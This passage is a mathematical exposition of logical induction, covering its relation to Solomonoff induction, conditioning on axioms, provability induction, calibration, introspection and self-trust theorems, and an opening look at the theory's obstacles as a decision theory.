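Since the limit never rules out anything the theory leaves open, it can also be used to learn from observations. The benchmark is Solomonoff's ideal predictor of a sequence of 0s and 1s, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents as an attempt to build a universal predictor from the idea of computability.

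The attempt starts with *computable measures*. Each is a program that gives every finite string x a probability μ(x), with μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). Mixing them all with positive weights w₁, w₂ and so on gives

ξ(x) = w₁·μ₁(x) + w₂·μ₂(x) + …

This mixture gives every string at least wᵢ times the probability that μᵢ gives it, so its logarithmic score is at most log(1/wᵢ) worse than that of μᵢ. The market of Kelly bettors has the same kind of guarantee.

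No program can compute the mixture. Sterkenburg traces the difficulty to an argument that Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a program can run, a second program can generate a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives at most 50%. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it, so no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern.

Solomonoff, and later Leonid Levin, responded by admitting more hypotheses. A *semimeasure* can give x0 and x1 together less probability than x, which allows for programs that print x and then print nothing more. The program that computes a hypothesis also only has to produce estimates that rise toward each probability, without indicating how close they are. A single program can list all hypotheses of this kind, and a weighted mixture of them, M, is also a hypothesis of this kind, called a *universal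 semimeasure*.

To compare M with a logical inductor, add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the language, with no axioms about them. The price of the string 01101 is then the price of "not b₁, and b₂, and b₃, and not b₄, and b₅". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limit *dominates* M, meaning that for some constant C above zero, the limiting price of every string x is at least C·M(x). Whatever sequence appears, the limit's total logarithmic score is therefore at most log(1/C) worse than M's.

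The proof again uses a trader who looks for bargains. Suppose M gives a string a probability of 25% and the market charges 1 cent a share for it. A dollar buys 100 shares, which pay out $25 on average if M supplies the probabilities. The trader can't compute M, but it can use the rising estimates, which are never too high. Some sequence must pay out at least the average. If the limit didn't dominate M, the trader could find ever better bargains of this kind and make unlimited plausible gains from a bounded stake.

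M doesn't dominate the limit in return. To show this, Garrabrant and colleagues consider sequences whose nth bit is 1 if the nth program prints 1, 0 if it prints 0, and either value otherwise. These requirements are consistent, and a program can list them by running all programs side by side, so the limit gives a positive probability to all of them holding together. But no program can generate such a sequence, because another program could then look up its own bit in the sequence and print the opposite.

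M must give these sequences a total probability of zero. Suppose it gave them 10%. Then at some length, the strings that begin correct sequences have a total weight of at most 12%, and a program could store this finite list. To choose a later bit, the program waits until M's rising estimates give at least 8% to continuations of these strings, then picks the bit with more of that weight. If that bit were wrong, at least 4% would be on incorrect continuations, leaving at most 8% for the correct sequences, which have 10%. So the program would always choose correctly, which is impossible.

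For similar reasons, M gives probability zero to the completions of PA. Conditioning M on more and more of PA's axioms therefore can't produce good beliefs about arithmetic, because it means dividing by probabilities that approach zero. A logical inductor over pure logic doesn't have this problem.

### Adding an axiom

A logical inductor's conditional prices given a new axiom ψ form a logical inductor over the theory with ψ added. This also works for an infinite list of new axioms, if a program can generate them efficiently and the market conditions on one more each day. Conditioning on the axioms of PA therefore turns a logical inductor that starts with no axioms into a logical inductor over PA.

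The proof turns every trade at the conditional prices into a package of trades at the original ones. Suppose "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents and ψ costs 40 cents, so the conditional price of φ is 30 cents. A trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" for 12 cents and sells 0.3 of a share of ψ for 12 cents. If ψ is false, the trader gains and loses nothing. If ψ is true, the trader gains 70 cents when φ is true and loses 30 cents when it is false, as if it had bought φ for 30 cents. So a trader who could exploit the conditional market could exploit the original market by buying such packages.

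The packages involve dividing by the price of the new axioms, so the argument would fail if that price went to zero. It doesn't, because the price of a consistent list of axioms has a positive limit. On days when incoherent prices push a conditional price up to its cap of $1, the trader can stop buying, because nobody profits by paying a full dollar for a share.

### Why "PA is consistent" never reaches certainty

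The sentence "PA is consistent" is independent of PA, so its limiting price in a logical inductor over PA is strictly between $0 and $1, and that price need not be high.

The market eventually puts a high price on the claim that any given finite search for a contradiction in PA will fail, even if the search is far too long for anyone to carry out. Let f be any function that a program can compute, however fast it grows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the day-n price of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches $1 as n increases.

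These two results are compatible because PA can prove each of the finite statements by checking all the proofs up to a given length, but it can't prove the general statement that it is consistent. In the completions where PA is inconsistent, the supposed proof of a contradiction has a *non-standard* length, a number larger than 1, 2, 3 and every other ordinary number. No finite check conflicts with it, so the deductive process never rules these completions out.

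A program could meet the guarantee about finite searches by treating every theory as consistent until a contradiction turns up. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also prove that if an efficient program lists an infinite sequence of inconsistent theories, the day-n price of "the nth theory is inconsistent" approaches $1, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by then. And if ZFC, a stronger theory than PA, is consistent, the prices that a logical inductor over PA gives to "this finite search finds no contradiction in ZFC" also approach $1.

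A computable method with the market's other properties must give up Gaifman inductivity, and the uncertainty about PA shows what that means. Hutter and colleagues measured support for a general law by dividing its probability by the probability of the cases checked so far. Suppose "PA is consistent" has a limiting price of 70 cents. Each of its cases has a limiting price of $1, and so does any finite number of them together. The ratio is 0.7 after one case or a trillion, so at the limiting prices, confirmed cases never make the general claim more likely.

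Most mathematicians are much more than 70% confident that PA is consistent, and they might count the market's lower price as a defect. Conditioning the market on "PA is consistent" gives a logical inductor over the stronger theory, but the consistency of that theory is also independent of it.

### One theory, many limits

All logical inductors over PA agree in the limit about the sentences that PA proves or disproves, but they can disagree about the rest. Conditioning can produce such a disagreement. Let ψ be an independent sentence with a limiting price of 40 cents, and let c be a new propositional symbol that appears in no axiom. Suppose "ψ or c" has a limiting price of 70 cents. Conditioning on "ψ or c" treats it as a new axiom and raises the limiting price of ψ to 0.4/0.7, or about 57 cents. The new axiom adds no theorems about arithmetic, because c can be true whether or not ψ is. Keeping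 only the prices of arithmetical sentences therefore gives another logical inductor over PA, with a different limiting price for ψ.

MIRI researcher Sam Eisenstat studied how much freedom there is in what the prices settle on, using a variant of logical inductors described in the note *Universal Inductors*. The prices of universal inductors are coherent every day, which is possible because they start without any axioms. They take in theories only by conditioning. Eisenstat proved that their limits are *dense* among all probability distributions over infinite bit sequences. This means that for any distribution, any finite list of strings and any margin of error, some universal inductor's limiting probabilities match the distribution on every string in the list to within that margin.

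So one can choose a finite set of limiting probabilities almost at will, including a probability of one in a trillion that the first bit is a 1. The constant C in the Occam bound must then be tiny. The bound constrains how each inductor prices the infinitely many complex sentences, but different inductors can still assign different probabilities to a simple one.

The approximation fails if it has to hold for all events at once. Each logical inductor is a program, so their limits can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many infinite bit sequences to number. For each sequence, there is a distribution that puts all its probability on that sequence. To come within ten percentage points of this distribution on every event, a limit must give the sequence at least 90%, and it can do so for only one sequence. Most of these distributions therefore have no limit that close to them.

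Averaging two logical inductors doesn't always give another logical inductor. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* constructs a counterexample with two markets over PA. The nth sentence is true exactly when the first market prices it below 50 cents on day n. The first market's price approaches 50 cents, because efficient traders could profit if it didn't. The second market can't be exploited even by much slower traders, who have time to compute the first market's prices, so it prices each true sentence near $1 and each false one near $0. The average of the two prices is about 75 cents when the sentence is true and 25 cents when it is false. A trader can tell from this average whether the sentence is true, and make about 25 cents each time.

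Sam Eisenstat, commenting on *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, asked whether a weighted average of two *limits* is always the limit of some logical inductor. The answer is again no, because two different limits have more weighted averages than there are programs, so most of these averages aren't the limit of any inductor. This counting argument doesn't cover averages whose weights a program can compute, and the comment leaves that more interesting case open. *Universal Inductors* leaves open the related question of whether any two limits dominate each other in the way that they both dominate M.

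### A trader that beats the limit

In *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* (2018), the forum author Diffractor points out that an efficient trader would exploit a market that posted its limiting prices every day from the start.

The trader goes through all finite bit strings in order of length, spending a dollar on a different one each day and selling the previous day's shares first. The prices never change, so it always gets its dollar back and is never more than $1 down. The prices of the 1,024 strings of length ten add up to $1, so at least one string costs no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar. On the day the trader buys that string, it holds at least 1,024 shares and may be $1,023 ahead. The possible gain grows without limit as the strings get longer.

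In an ordinary logical inductor, prices can fall after the trader buys and before it sells, and its losses can add up. The trader's success against the limit therefore depends on the prices not changing.

For theories like PA, the post builds its strings from statements about the consistency of stronger and stronger theories. A reply correctly points out that some of the combinations are impossible, because the consistency of a stronger theory implies that of a weaker one. Self-referential sentences can replace the consistency statements, and the problem doesn't arise with new symbols like b₁ and b₂.

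This doesn't contradict the existence theorem, since the limit isn't a market and no program can compute it. But it shows that the criterion doesn't measure how good a set of beliefs is. A market with absurd prices on day 23 can satisfy the criterion even though the coherent probabilities it is approaching would fail it. Diffractor concludes that the criterion is too strong, because it restricts how prices approach the limit rather than what the limit is like.

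The post suggests two ways to weaken the definition of exploitation. One is to count a trader's unlimited gains only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability. The other is to require that the trader's worth in some world grow toward infinity, rather than spike on rare days and be −$1 on most others.

Neither change is enough alone. The reply sketches a trader that defeats the requirement of steady growth. The trader buys ever longer "and" sentences, spending 50 cents on the first, 25 on the second and so on, and picks them so that one share of the nth costs at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. It therefore owns at least one share of each, and in a world where all of them are true, the trader's worth grows forever.

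Requiring a positive probability doesn't stop Diffractor's trader either, if we use the limit's own probabilities. The trader buys every string of each length, so it has unlimited spikes in every world where the price of the sequence's first n bits goes to zero as n grows. Under the probabilities of a fair coin, this price goes to zero with certainty. The limit dominates M, which dominates the fair coin's probabilities, so these worlds have a positive probability in the limit too.

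The two changes work when combined. At the limiting prices, a trader's average net worth over all completions is always zero. If the trader can't lose more than $1, then on any given day it can be $99 or more ahead in at most 1% of the completions by weight, and $999 or more ahead in at most 0.1%. Its net worth therefore can't grow toward infinity in any set of completions with positive probability.

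This repair has a drawback, because the rule that makes the limit exploitable also keeps the prices of independent sentences from settling at zero. Under the repair, if such a price did settle at zero, the worlds where the sentence is true would have probability zero, and the trader who buys at 50, 25 and 12.5 cents would no longer count as exploiting the market.

Unpublished work on a similar weakening, with a proof mostly by Eisenstat, suggests that little may be lost. Constant prices can pass the weaker test for one particular deductive process, but roughly speaking, a single method that passes it for *every* deductive process also meets the original criterion. A method that let the price of an independent sentence settle at zero for no reason would do badly with a process that later released that sentence as an axiom.

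## What the market learns before proofs arrive, and what it believes about itself

The program that prices every sentence at zero until its proof appears gets every theorem right in the limit, but its prices are useless as estimates before then. A logical inductor has to do better, because a trader can often spot a pattern among theorems long before their proofs appear and buy the theorems at low prices.

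*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives an example where an early estimate would matter. FairBot is a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one within a fixed search limit. It therefore treats an opponent whose cooperation takes slightly too long to prove the same as one that is certain to defect. The survey suggests using the price of "the opponent cooperates" in a logical inductor to measure confidence while the search continues.

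### Learning a rule that nobody can prove

Let g be a slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, and suppose PA can't prove this in general. For any given n, PA can still prove "g(n) is 0, 1 or 2" by writing out each step of the program's run. Suppose the proof for input n appears on day 2ⁿ. By day 1,000, the deductive process has produced proofs for only the first nine inputs, and the proof for input 1,000 is still about 10³⁰¹ days away.

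In a logical inductor, the price of the 1,000th sentence on day 1,000 may nevertheless be close to $1. *Provability induction* is the theorem that, for any sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that a program can write down in polynomial time,

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1.

If the theory refutes every sentence in the sequence, the day-n price of the nth sentence goes to 0. The sentences must be quick to write down, but their proofs or refutations can be any length. Garrabrant and colleagues describe such prices as correct *in a timely manner*, which means the error in the nth sentence's price on day n shrinks to zero as n grows.

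The proof uses a trader that buys one share of φₙ on a day n when the price is below 90 cents, then waits until φₙ is true in every plausible world before buying again. Each purchase gains at least 10 cents, and the trader never has more than 90 cents at risk. If the day-n price of φₙ fell below 90 cents on infinitely many days, the trader would exploit the market. The same argument works for any other price below a dollar.

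The trader must detect when a share has become safe, but checking this against all the released proofs can take exponential time. So on day n the trader runs each check for only about n steps, and treats a share as unsettled until a check finishes. It may detect a proof long after its release, but it always does eventually.

The general rule, "g outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input", isn't a theorem, so its price converges to less than $1. Even so, the market eventually prices each new case correctly and on time.

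Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the work of the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced remarkable formulas, often without proofs, and Hardy tried to verify them. Once enough of the formulas had turned out to be correct, Hardy had good reason to believe new ones even when he was still far from being able to prove them.

Pairing the nth sentence with the nth day is arbitrary. If a fast program can write φₙ, another can write every second sentence, or only sentences 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The theorem applies to these sequences too, so the price of sentence n² on day n also approaches $1.

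The theorem gives no bound on how large n must be. For LIA, the limit on each account's winnings gives a rough idea of how long the wait could be. If the patient trader is twentieth on TradingFirm's list, its account with a $1 budget can gain less than 3·2²¹ dollars, so it can make fewer than 63 million purchases at 10 cents' profit each. But it waits for a proof between purchases. A share bought on day 20 becomes safe around day 2²⁰, about a million, and one bought then becomes safe around day 2^1,000,000. As far as this argument shows, the market could therefore underprice the sentences for a number of days that takes a tower of millions of exponents to write down. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that they chose their traders to make the proofs easy, and that a cleverer trader would profit sooner.

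Provability induction also applies to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program eventually halts. But if a fast program can list programs that all halt, however long they take to do so, a logical inductor's day-n price for "the nth program halts" approaches $1. If the listed programs instead provably never halt, the price approaches $0, so the inductor is not simply pricing every sentence at $1.

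The hard cases are programs that run forever, though the theory can't prove that they do. The market treats them as it treats contradictions in PA. The limiting price of "this program halts" is above zero. But given a list of such programs and any computable function f, the day-n price of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" goes to zero as n grows.

### The price of a far digit

Truth values don't always follow a rule that a fast program could use. The Ackermann function A is a standard example of a function that grows extraordinarily fast. In its usual version, A(1,1) is 3, A(2,2) is 7, A(3,3) is 61, and A(4,4) is already

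2^(2^(2^65,536)) − 3.

Let sₙ be the sentence "digit number A(n,n) of π is a 7". The sentence is short for every n, but nobody can calculate the digit when n is 4 or more. Each sentence's price will eventually go to $0 or $1, but provability induction doesn't specify what the price should be before then.

A second theorem, *preemptive learning*, compares the price of φₙ on day n with the prices it will have later:

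- lim inf Pₙ(φₙ) = lim inf (the highest price of φₙ from day n on),
- lim sup Pₙ(φₙ) = lim sup (the lowest price of φₙ from day n on).

The "lim inf" of a sequence is the lowest level to which it keeps returning, and the "lim sup" is the highest. Suppose the market will eventually price each sₙ at 10 cents and keep it there for a long time before the digit is known. Then the highest price of sₙ from day n on is at least 10 cents, and the lowest is at most 10 cents. By the two equations, the day-n prices can't keep falling clearly below 10 cents or rising clearly above it, so they converge to 10 cents.

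A trader enforces this by buying a share of sₙ on day n for 7 cents and selling it when the price reaches 10 cents. It doesn't need to know the digit or wait for a proof. So if the market eventually prices the sentences according to some pattern, it learns to price the nth sentence that way by day n. A companion theorem, *persistence of knowledge*, covers later days. If the limiting prices of φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … approach numbers p₁, p₂, p₃, … that a fast program can calculate, then the largest gap between φₙ's price and pₙ on *any* day from n on also shrinks to zero as n grows.

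Neither theorem shows that the market ever arrives at 10 cents. For that, Garrabrant and colleagues need to define what it means for the digits to look random. Give every sentence φₙ a weight wₙ between 0 and 1. A fast program writes the formula for wₙ, and the formula may depend continuously on the prices up to day n, like a trader's order. The weights must add up to infinity. Let tₙ be 1 if φₙ is provable and 0 if it is refutable. The sequence is *pseudorandom with frequency p* if, for every weighting of this kind,

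(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p.

If all the weights are 0 or 1, a weighting picks out some of the sentences, and the condition means that no available rule can pick out an infinite part of the list with a different rate of truth. If the truth values came from tosses of a biased coin, the sequence would be pseudorandom with probability 1.

The theorem is that if a fast program can write a sequence of decidable sentences that is pseudorandom with frequency p, the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to p. Suppose the frequency is 10%, but the price of sₙ on day n kept dropping to 8 cents. A trader could buy on those days. The sizes of its orders are a weighting of the permitted kind, so pseudorandomness guarantees that in the long run 10% of the shares it buys pay out. It gains 2 cents a share on average, and it limits its risk by never holding more than one unsettled share in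 total. A list of theorems is pseudorandom with frequency 1, which lets Garrabrant and colleagues derive provability induction from this result in a few lines.

The 10% price for far digits of π therefore depends on the assumption that no rule of this kind selects digits that are sevens more or less than 10% of the time. If such a rule exists, traders will use it, and the price shouldn't stay at 10%.

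A logical inductor passes the Benford test under a similar assumption about powers of 3. Unlike the 2015 algorithm's condition, this one doesn't require truth values to approach their frequency at any particular speed, but it lets the testing rules use the market's prices as well.

### Prices that add up before anyone knows the answer

Provability induction covers the claim "g(n) is 0, 1 or 2" but not the separate claims "g(n) = 0", "g(n) = 1" and "g(n) = 2". Only one of them is true for each n, and perhaps no fast program can compute which. Their prices on day n still have to add up to about a dollar.

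Suppose three claims cost 30, 40 and 50 cents, and it is provable that exactly one of them is true. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20, wait until exactly one of the three is true in every plausible world, and pay out $1. Before the proof arrives, there may be plausible worlds where all three claims are true and the trader is down $1.80, so it keeps only one such trade open at a time. If the prices summed to more than $1.10 on infinitely many days, this trader would exploit the market. If the sum were too low on infinitely many days, a trader that buys all three would exploit it in the same way.

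The individual prices can change a lot while their sum stays the same. For example, evidence from a faster helper program might change the three prices from 33 cents each to 20, 20 and 60. Or suppose exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, but it is hard to tell which three. The market learns to make the seven prices add up to about $3. As work on a group continues, one sentence's price may drop to zero because the sentence is refuted, and another's may rise because a likely claim implies it. The other prices adjust to preserve the total.

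*Affine coherence* extends this to every linear relation between truth values. Take a series of weighted sums

Aₙ = c + α₁φ₁ + … + αₖφₖ,

where the numbers and sentences can change with n. A fast program has to write the sums, their coefficients may depend continuously on the prices, and the total size of the coefficients has to stay bounded. Write P∞(Aₙ) for the value of Aₙ at the limiting prices. Then

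lim inf (lowest value of Aₙ in any consistent world) ≤ lim inf P∞(Aₙ) ≤ lim inf Pₙ(Aₙ),

and the same holds for lim sup with "highest" and the inequalities reversed. For example, if an error in the helper program always implies g(n) = 0, then "g(n) = 0" minus "the helper fails on n" is never negative in a consistent world. On day n, the first sentence's price therefore can't stay clearly below the second's.

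This is approximate coherence, but only along sequences. Each pattern has its own day after which the error stays below, say, one cent, and there are infinitely many patterns. On any given day, the market hasn't yet learned most of them, so its prices are never all roughly coherent at once. The theorem also doesn't guarantee anything about a particular triple, such as the three claims about g(1,000), because that triple could be among the finitely many exceptions.

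Judging the price of a single sentence requires looking at the sequences it belongs to. "g(32) = 17" belongs to the sequence "g(n) = 17", the sequence "g(32) = n", and many others. The hope is that the market learns several of these patterns before it is feasible to run g on 32. Inductive coherence, the April 2016 condition, required probabilities to sum to 1 only for triples of sentences. It follows from affine coherence and the coherence of the limit.

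### When calibration looks terrible

The theorems so far start from a real pattern and show that the market finds it. Calibration starts from the market's prices instead. If the market often prices sentences at about 80 cents, are about 80% of them true?

The calibration theorem applies to any sequence of decidable sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that a fast program can write. Suppose the number of days n on which the price of φₙ falls between a and b grows without limit. (A day when the price is near the edge of this range counts as a fraction of a day.) If the proportion of true sentences among those counted so far converges, its limit is between a and b. If it doesn't converge, it still keeps coming back arbitrarily close to the range.

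Calibration alone is a weak property, because a forecaster can fake it. Suppose 100 claims are certain and another 100 have a 60% chance each of being true. A forecaster who gives all 200 a probability of 80% will find that about 160 are true, which is exactly 80%, though every single forecast is wrong by 20 points. *Unbiasedness* rules out this trick. For any weighting of the kind used to define pseudorandomness, the average error

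(w₁(P₁(φ₁) − t₁) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(φₙ) − tₙ)) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

keeps returning arbitrarily close to 0, and if it converges, it converges to 0. If a fast program could recognise the certain claims in an endless series of this kind, it could put all the weight on them. The average error would then stay at −20 points, which the theorem forbids.

The condition "if it converges" matters because the proportion of true sentences can swing up and down forever. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in cluster k are all equivalent to "digit number A(k,k) of π is even". For someone who can't predict the digits, the right price for every sentence is 50 cents. But each cluster is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones combined, so at least 90% of the sentences so far are true after a true cluster, and no more than about 10%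 are true after a false one. A reasoner who always gives the right answer of 50% therefore looks badly miscalibrated at the end of every cluster from the second on.

Checking the market's conditional probabilities, given how the earlier sentences turned out, would not correct for this. By the nth sentence there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible combinations of earlier results, and the small errors in all of these would swamp any estimate of the sentence's own probability.

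A stronger theorem holds when feedback is timely. Suppose a weighting uses only sentences on certain days f(1), f(2), f(3), …, and an algorithm can work out the truth of each of these sentences in time proportional to the number of the next such day. Then the average error converges to 0, even if the frequency of truth doesn't converge. In the cluster example, the weighting could use one sentence from each of a few clusters, spaced so far apart that the answer to one is available before the next comes up. The market is unbiased on these sentences in the long run. No feedback arrives inside a cluster with a billion sentences, so this theorem doesn't rule out day-n prices that are pure guesswork.

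Another theorem fills that gap by weakening the definition of pseudorandomness to consider only *patient* weightings, which place no more than some fixed total weight between day n and a later day f(n). A trader with bounded risk can hold only a limited number of unsettled shares, so patient weightings correspond to the trades it can afford. If the rate of truth in the clusters is 50% under every patient weighting, the day-n price converges to 50 cents after all. The theorem also holds when the right probability varies from sentence to sentence, as long as a formula of the permitted kind gives that probability.

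### Expected values

The market's prices are numbers, so reasoning about them requires expected values as well as probabilities. A *logically uncertain variable* is a formula that the underlying theory proves to have exactly one value. One example is the proportion of sevens among the first 10^100 digits of π, which is fixed but which nobody knows exactly. For simplicity, Garrabrant and colleagues work with variables between 0 and 1.

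Before the market has learned that a variable has only one value, the obvious way to compute its expected value can give an impossible answer. That method divides the range into small intervals, multiplies each interval's value by its probability, and adds up the results. Suppose the variable lies between 0 and 1, and the market prices each of ten intervals, starting at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, at 30 cents. The sum is 0.3 × (0 + 0.1 + … + 0.9) = 1.35, which is above the variable's maximum.

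Garrabrant and colleagues instead define the expected value of X, with precision k, as

Eₖ(X) = (1/k) · [P(X > 0) + P(X > 1/k) + … + P(X > (k−1)/k)].

If X > 0 costs $1, X > 1/4 costs 80 cents, X > 1/2 costs 40 cents and X > 3/4 costs 10 cents, the expected value of X at precision 4 is the sum of the prices divided by 4, or 2.30/4 = 0.575. The result is always between 0 and 1, even if the prices contradict each other. On day n, the market's expectation Eₙ uses that day's prices and a precision of n.

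These expectations behave as expected values should, but again only asymptotically. The expectation of any one variable converges. If the theory proves that Zₙ = aXₙ + bYₙ for every n, the day-n expectation of Zₙ approaches a times that of Xₙ plus b times that of Yₙ. Let 1(φ) be the variable that equals 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. The difference between the day-n expectation of 1(φₙ) and the day-n price of φₙ goes to zero as n grows. The two can differ at first because the market prices "1(φₙ) > 1/2" and φₙ as separate sentences and has to learn that they are equivalent. The theorems about timely learning, unbiasedness and pseudorandomness all have versions for expectations.

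### "My price today is below 80 cents"

A logical inductor is a program, and PA can describe programs, so some sentences are about the market's own prices. One example is "the price of φₙ on day n is between 60 and 80 cents". By the *introspection* theorem, the market learns to price such sentences correctly on the same day. If ψₙ stands for "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ", then

- Pₙ(ψₙ) > 1 − εₙ if the price of φₙ is inside the range by more than δₙ,
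- Pₙ(ψₙ) < εₙ if the price is outside the range by more than δₙ.

The margins δₙ can shrink to zero along any sequence that a fast program can calculate, and the errors εₙ also shrink to zero. A trader whose formula includes the day's price of φₙ enforces this by buying ψₙ when that price is well inside the range. The theorem guarantees nothing within δₙ of either end of the range, because the trader's order has to change gradually there.

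That gap is what protects the market from paradox. Let χₙ be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below 80 cents". At 70 cents, χₙ is true, so a buyer gains 30 cents a share. At 90 cents it is false, and a seller gains 90. Consider a trader that buys a full share at any price below 80 cents by more than 1/n dollars, and less as the price gets closer to 80. If the price were below 79 cents on infinitely many days, this trader would exploit the market. A similar seller makes sure that the price can't be above 81 cents infinitely often. The same argument works for every margin, so

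Pₙ(χₙ) → 0.80.

Each χₙ is still either true or false. It is true if its price on day n is slightly below 80 cents, and false if the price is exactly 80 cents or slightly above. By unbiasedness, the proportion of true sentences among the χₙ keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80%. If 90% were true in the long run, a trader could buy at about 80 cents and gain 10 cents a share on average. So the price is usually just below 80 cents and sometimes not, and no efficient trader can reliably tell which. After day n, anyone with enough time can find out by recalculating that day's price to many decimal places, and the price of χₙ eventually moves to $0 or $1.

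Garrabrant and colleagues suggest imagining a friend with a very precise brain scanner, who asks how likely you think it is that "you will assign a probability below 80% to this claim at 10 a.m. tomorrow". If you become sure the claim is true, you have a reason to doubt it, and if you become sure it is false, you have a reason to believe it. Your confidence ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell what the scanner will show.

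*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) has a similar example with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about the output probabilities of machines that can themselves consult the device. A machine asks whether its own probability of printing a 1 is above one half, then prints the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, or always answered no, it would be wrong. The only consistent solution is for the machine to print a 1 with a probability of exactly one half, which requires the oracle to answer at random. A logical inductor is an ordinary program that uses no randomness. Its prices come ever closer to the threshold but never reach a perfect solution.

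### Trusting later prices

The market can also price claims about its own future. Let m = f(n) be a day after day n, such as day 2ⁿ. The only other condition on f is that a program can calculate f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). The theorem called *no expected net update* is that

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ[Pₘ(φₙ)] → 0.

Today's price matches what the market expects the price to be on day m. If the market gives a 50% chance that the later price will be 90 cents and a 50% chance that it will be 30 cents, today's price should be about 60 cents. Ordinary probability has the same rule for evidence. A detective who is certain that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that someone is guilty should already be convinced.

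Suppose φₙ costs 50 cents today, but the market's expected price for day m is 60 cents. A trader can buy a share of φₙ for 50 cents and sell for 60 cents a bundle of shares worth whatever φₙ costs on day m. By introspection, the market prices the share and the bundle almost equally on day m. The trader can then sell the share, use the money to buy back the bundle, and keep about 10 cents. This profit doesn't depend on whether φₙ is true or which way its price moves.

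A reasoner could satisfy this rule and still have no confidence in its later beliefs. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues' 2017 paper, a reasoner prices φ at 50 cents today and is sure that on day m it will price φ at $0 if φ is true and at $1 if φ is false. The expected later price is 50 cents, as the rule requires, but the later price will be as wrong as possible. To trust its later beliefs, the reasoner must also treat a high later price as evidence that φ is true.

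In formal logic, the corresponding kind of trust would be for a theory to prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" for every sentence φ. No consistent theory like PA can do this, because taking φ to be "0=1" would give a proof of the theory's own consistency, which Gödel showed is impossible. Löb's theorem shows more generally that such a theory can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only when it already proves φ. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that this is also a problem for several standard logics of knowledge and belief used in game theory, computer science and philosophy. These logics become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own beliefs. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid this.

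Logical induction replaces proof with a high price, and certainty with a high probability. Roughly, a market trusts its later prices if

P(φ today, given that the price of φ on day m is above p) is at least about p.

Learning that φ will later cost more than a sharp threshold, say 95 cents, does not always lead the market to give φ a probability of at least about 95% today, nor should it. For example, let λₙ be a sentence equivalent to "the price of λₙ on day m is below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, λₙ is certainly false. The combination "λₙ is true and its price on day m is at least 50 cents" is therefore refutable for every n, and a fast program can write it, so its day-n price goes to zero as n grows. Given the exact later price, today's market can thus price λₙ more accurately than the later market does.

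The *self-trust* theorem avoids this with a fuzzy threshold. Let I be a variable that is 0 if φₙ costs pₙ or less on day m, rises steadily to 1 as that price climbs from pₙ to pₙ + δₙ, and stays at 1 above that. Then, up to an error that shrinks to zero,

Eₙ[1(φₙ) · I] ≥ pₙ · Eₙ[I].

If pₙ is 95% and the expected value of I is 0.2, the left side must be at least about 0.19, and dividing that by 0.2 gives back the 95%. If the market assigns almost no probability to a high later price, the expected value of I is close to zero and the shrinking error may be larger than either side, so the theorem guarantees very little.

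For the self-referential sentence λₙ, the later price is extremely close to 50 cents. With a threshold that rises over a full cent, a price one millionth of a cent above 50 gives I a value of only a millionth. Both sides of the inequality are then close to zero, so λₙ no longer violates it. The market's probability for λₙ is close to zero given that the later price is *exactly* 50 cents, but about 50% given only that the price is extremely close to 50 cents.

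These theorems cover prices on later days that a program can name, but they don't automatically extend to the limiting price. PA can't prove its own consistency, and if it were inconsistent, the proofs that prices settle at sensible values would no longer apply. If a market gives "PA is consistent" a 70% probability, its expected value for the limiting price of "0=0" may therefore be only about 70 cents, even while "0=0" itself trades at nearly a dollar.

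Self-trust results concern how one market's prices relate to its own later prices. The forum post *what comes with cheap math* describes an attempt to extend such results to trust in other reasoners, by translating a philosophical account of when to defer to an expert's probabilities into logical induction. Its author wants to model both human scientific and philosophical progress and AI systems that improve over time as logical inductors, and to ask within that model when people would be justified in trusting an AI.

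## Changes to the theory since 2016: action, speed and other logics

The 2016 criterion is still the standard form of the theory. *Math for AI safety* presents it as one answer to how an agent should assign something like probabilities to statements before proving or refuting them. Later researchers have mostly kept the criterion and built related theories to cover what it leaves out. The largest omission is how to act, since a logical inductor only forms beliefs.

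### Actions that the agent never takes

An obvious way to act on beliefs is to choose the action with the highest expected payoff, conditional on taking it. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, showed that this can fail even in a choice between $5 and $10. In the example, a program uses a logical inductor's conditional prices to choose one of the two sums each day. With some logical inductors, it ends up always taking the $5.

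Such an inductor gives one trader nearly all the influence over these prices. The trader bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and nothing if it takes the $10. The first bet is accurate, and the second works like the packages of shares behind conditional prices, so it is void unless the agent takes the $10. The agent sees an expected payoff of zero for the $10 and takes the $5. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day. Other traders can bet that the $10 is worth having, but their bets are void too, so they never profit from being right.

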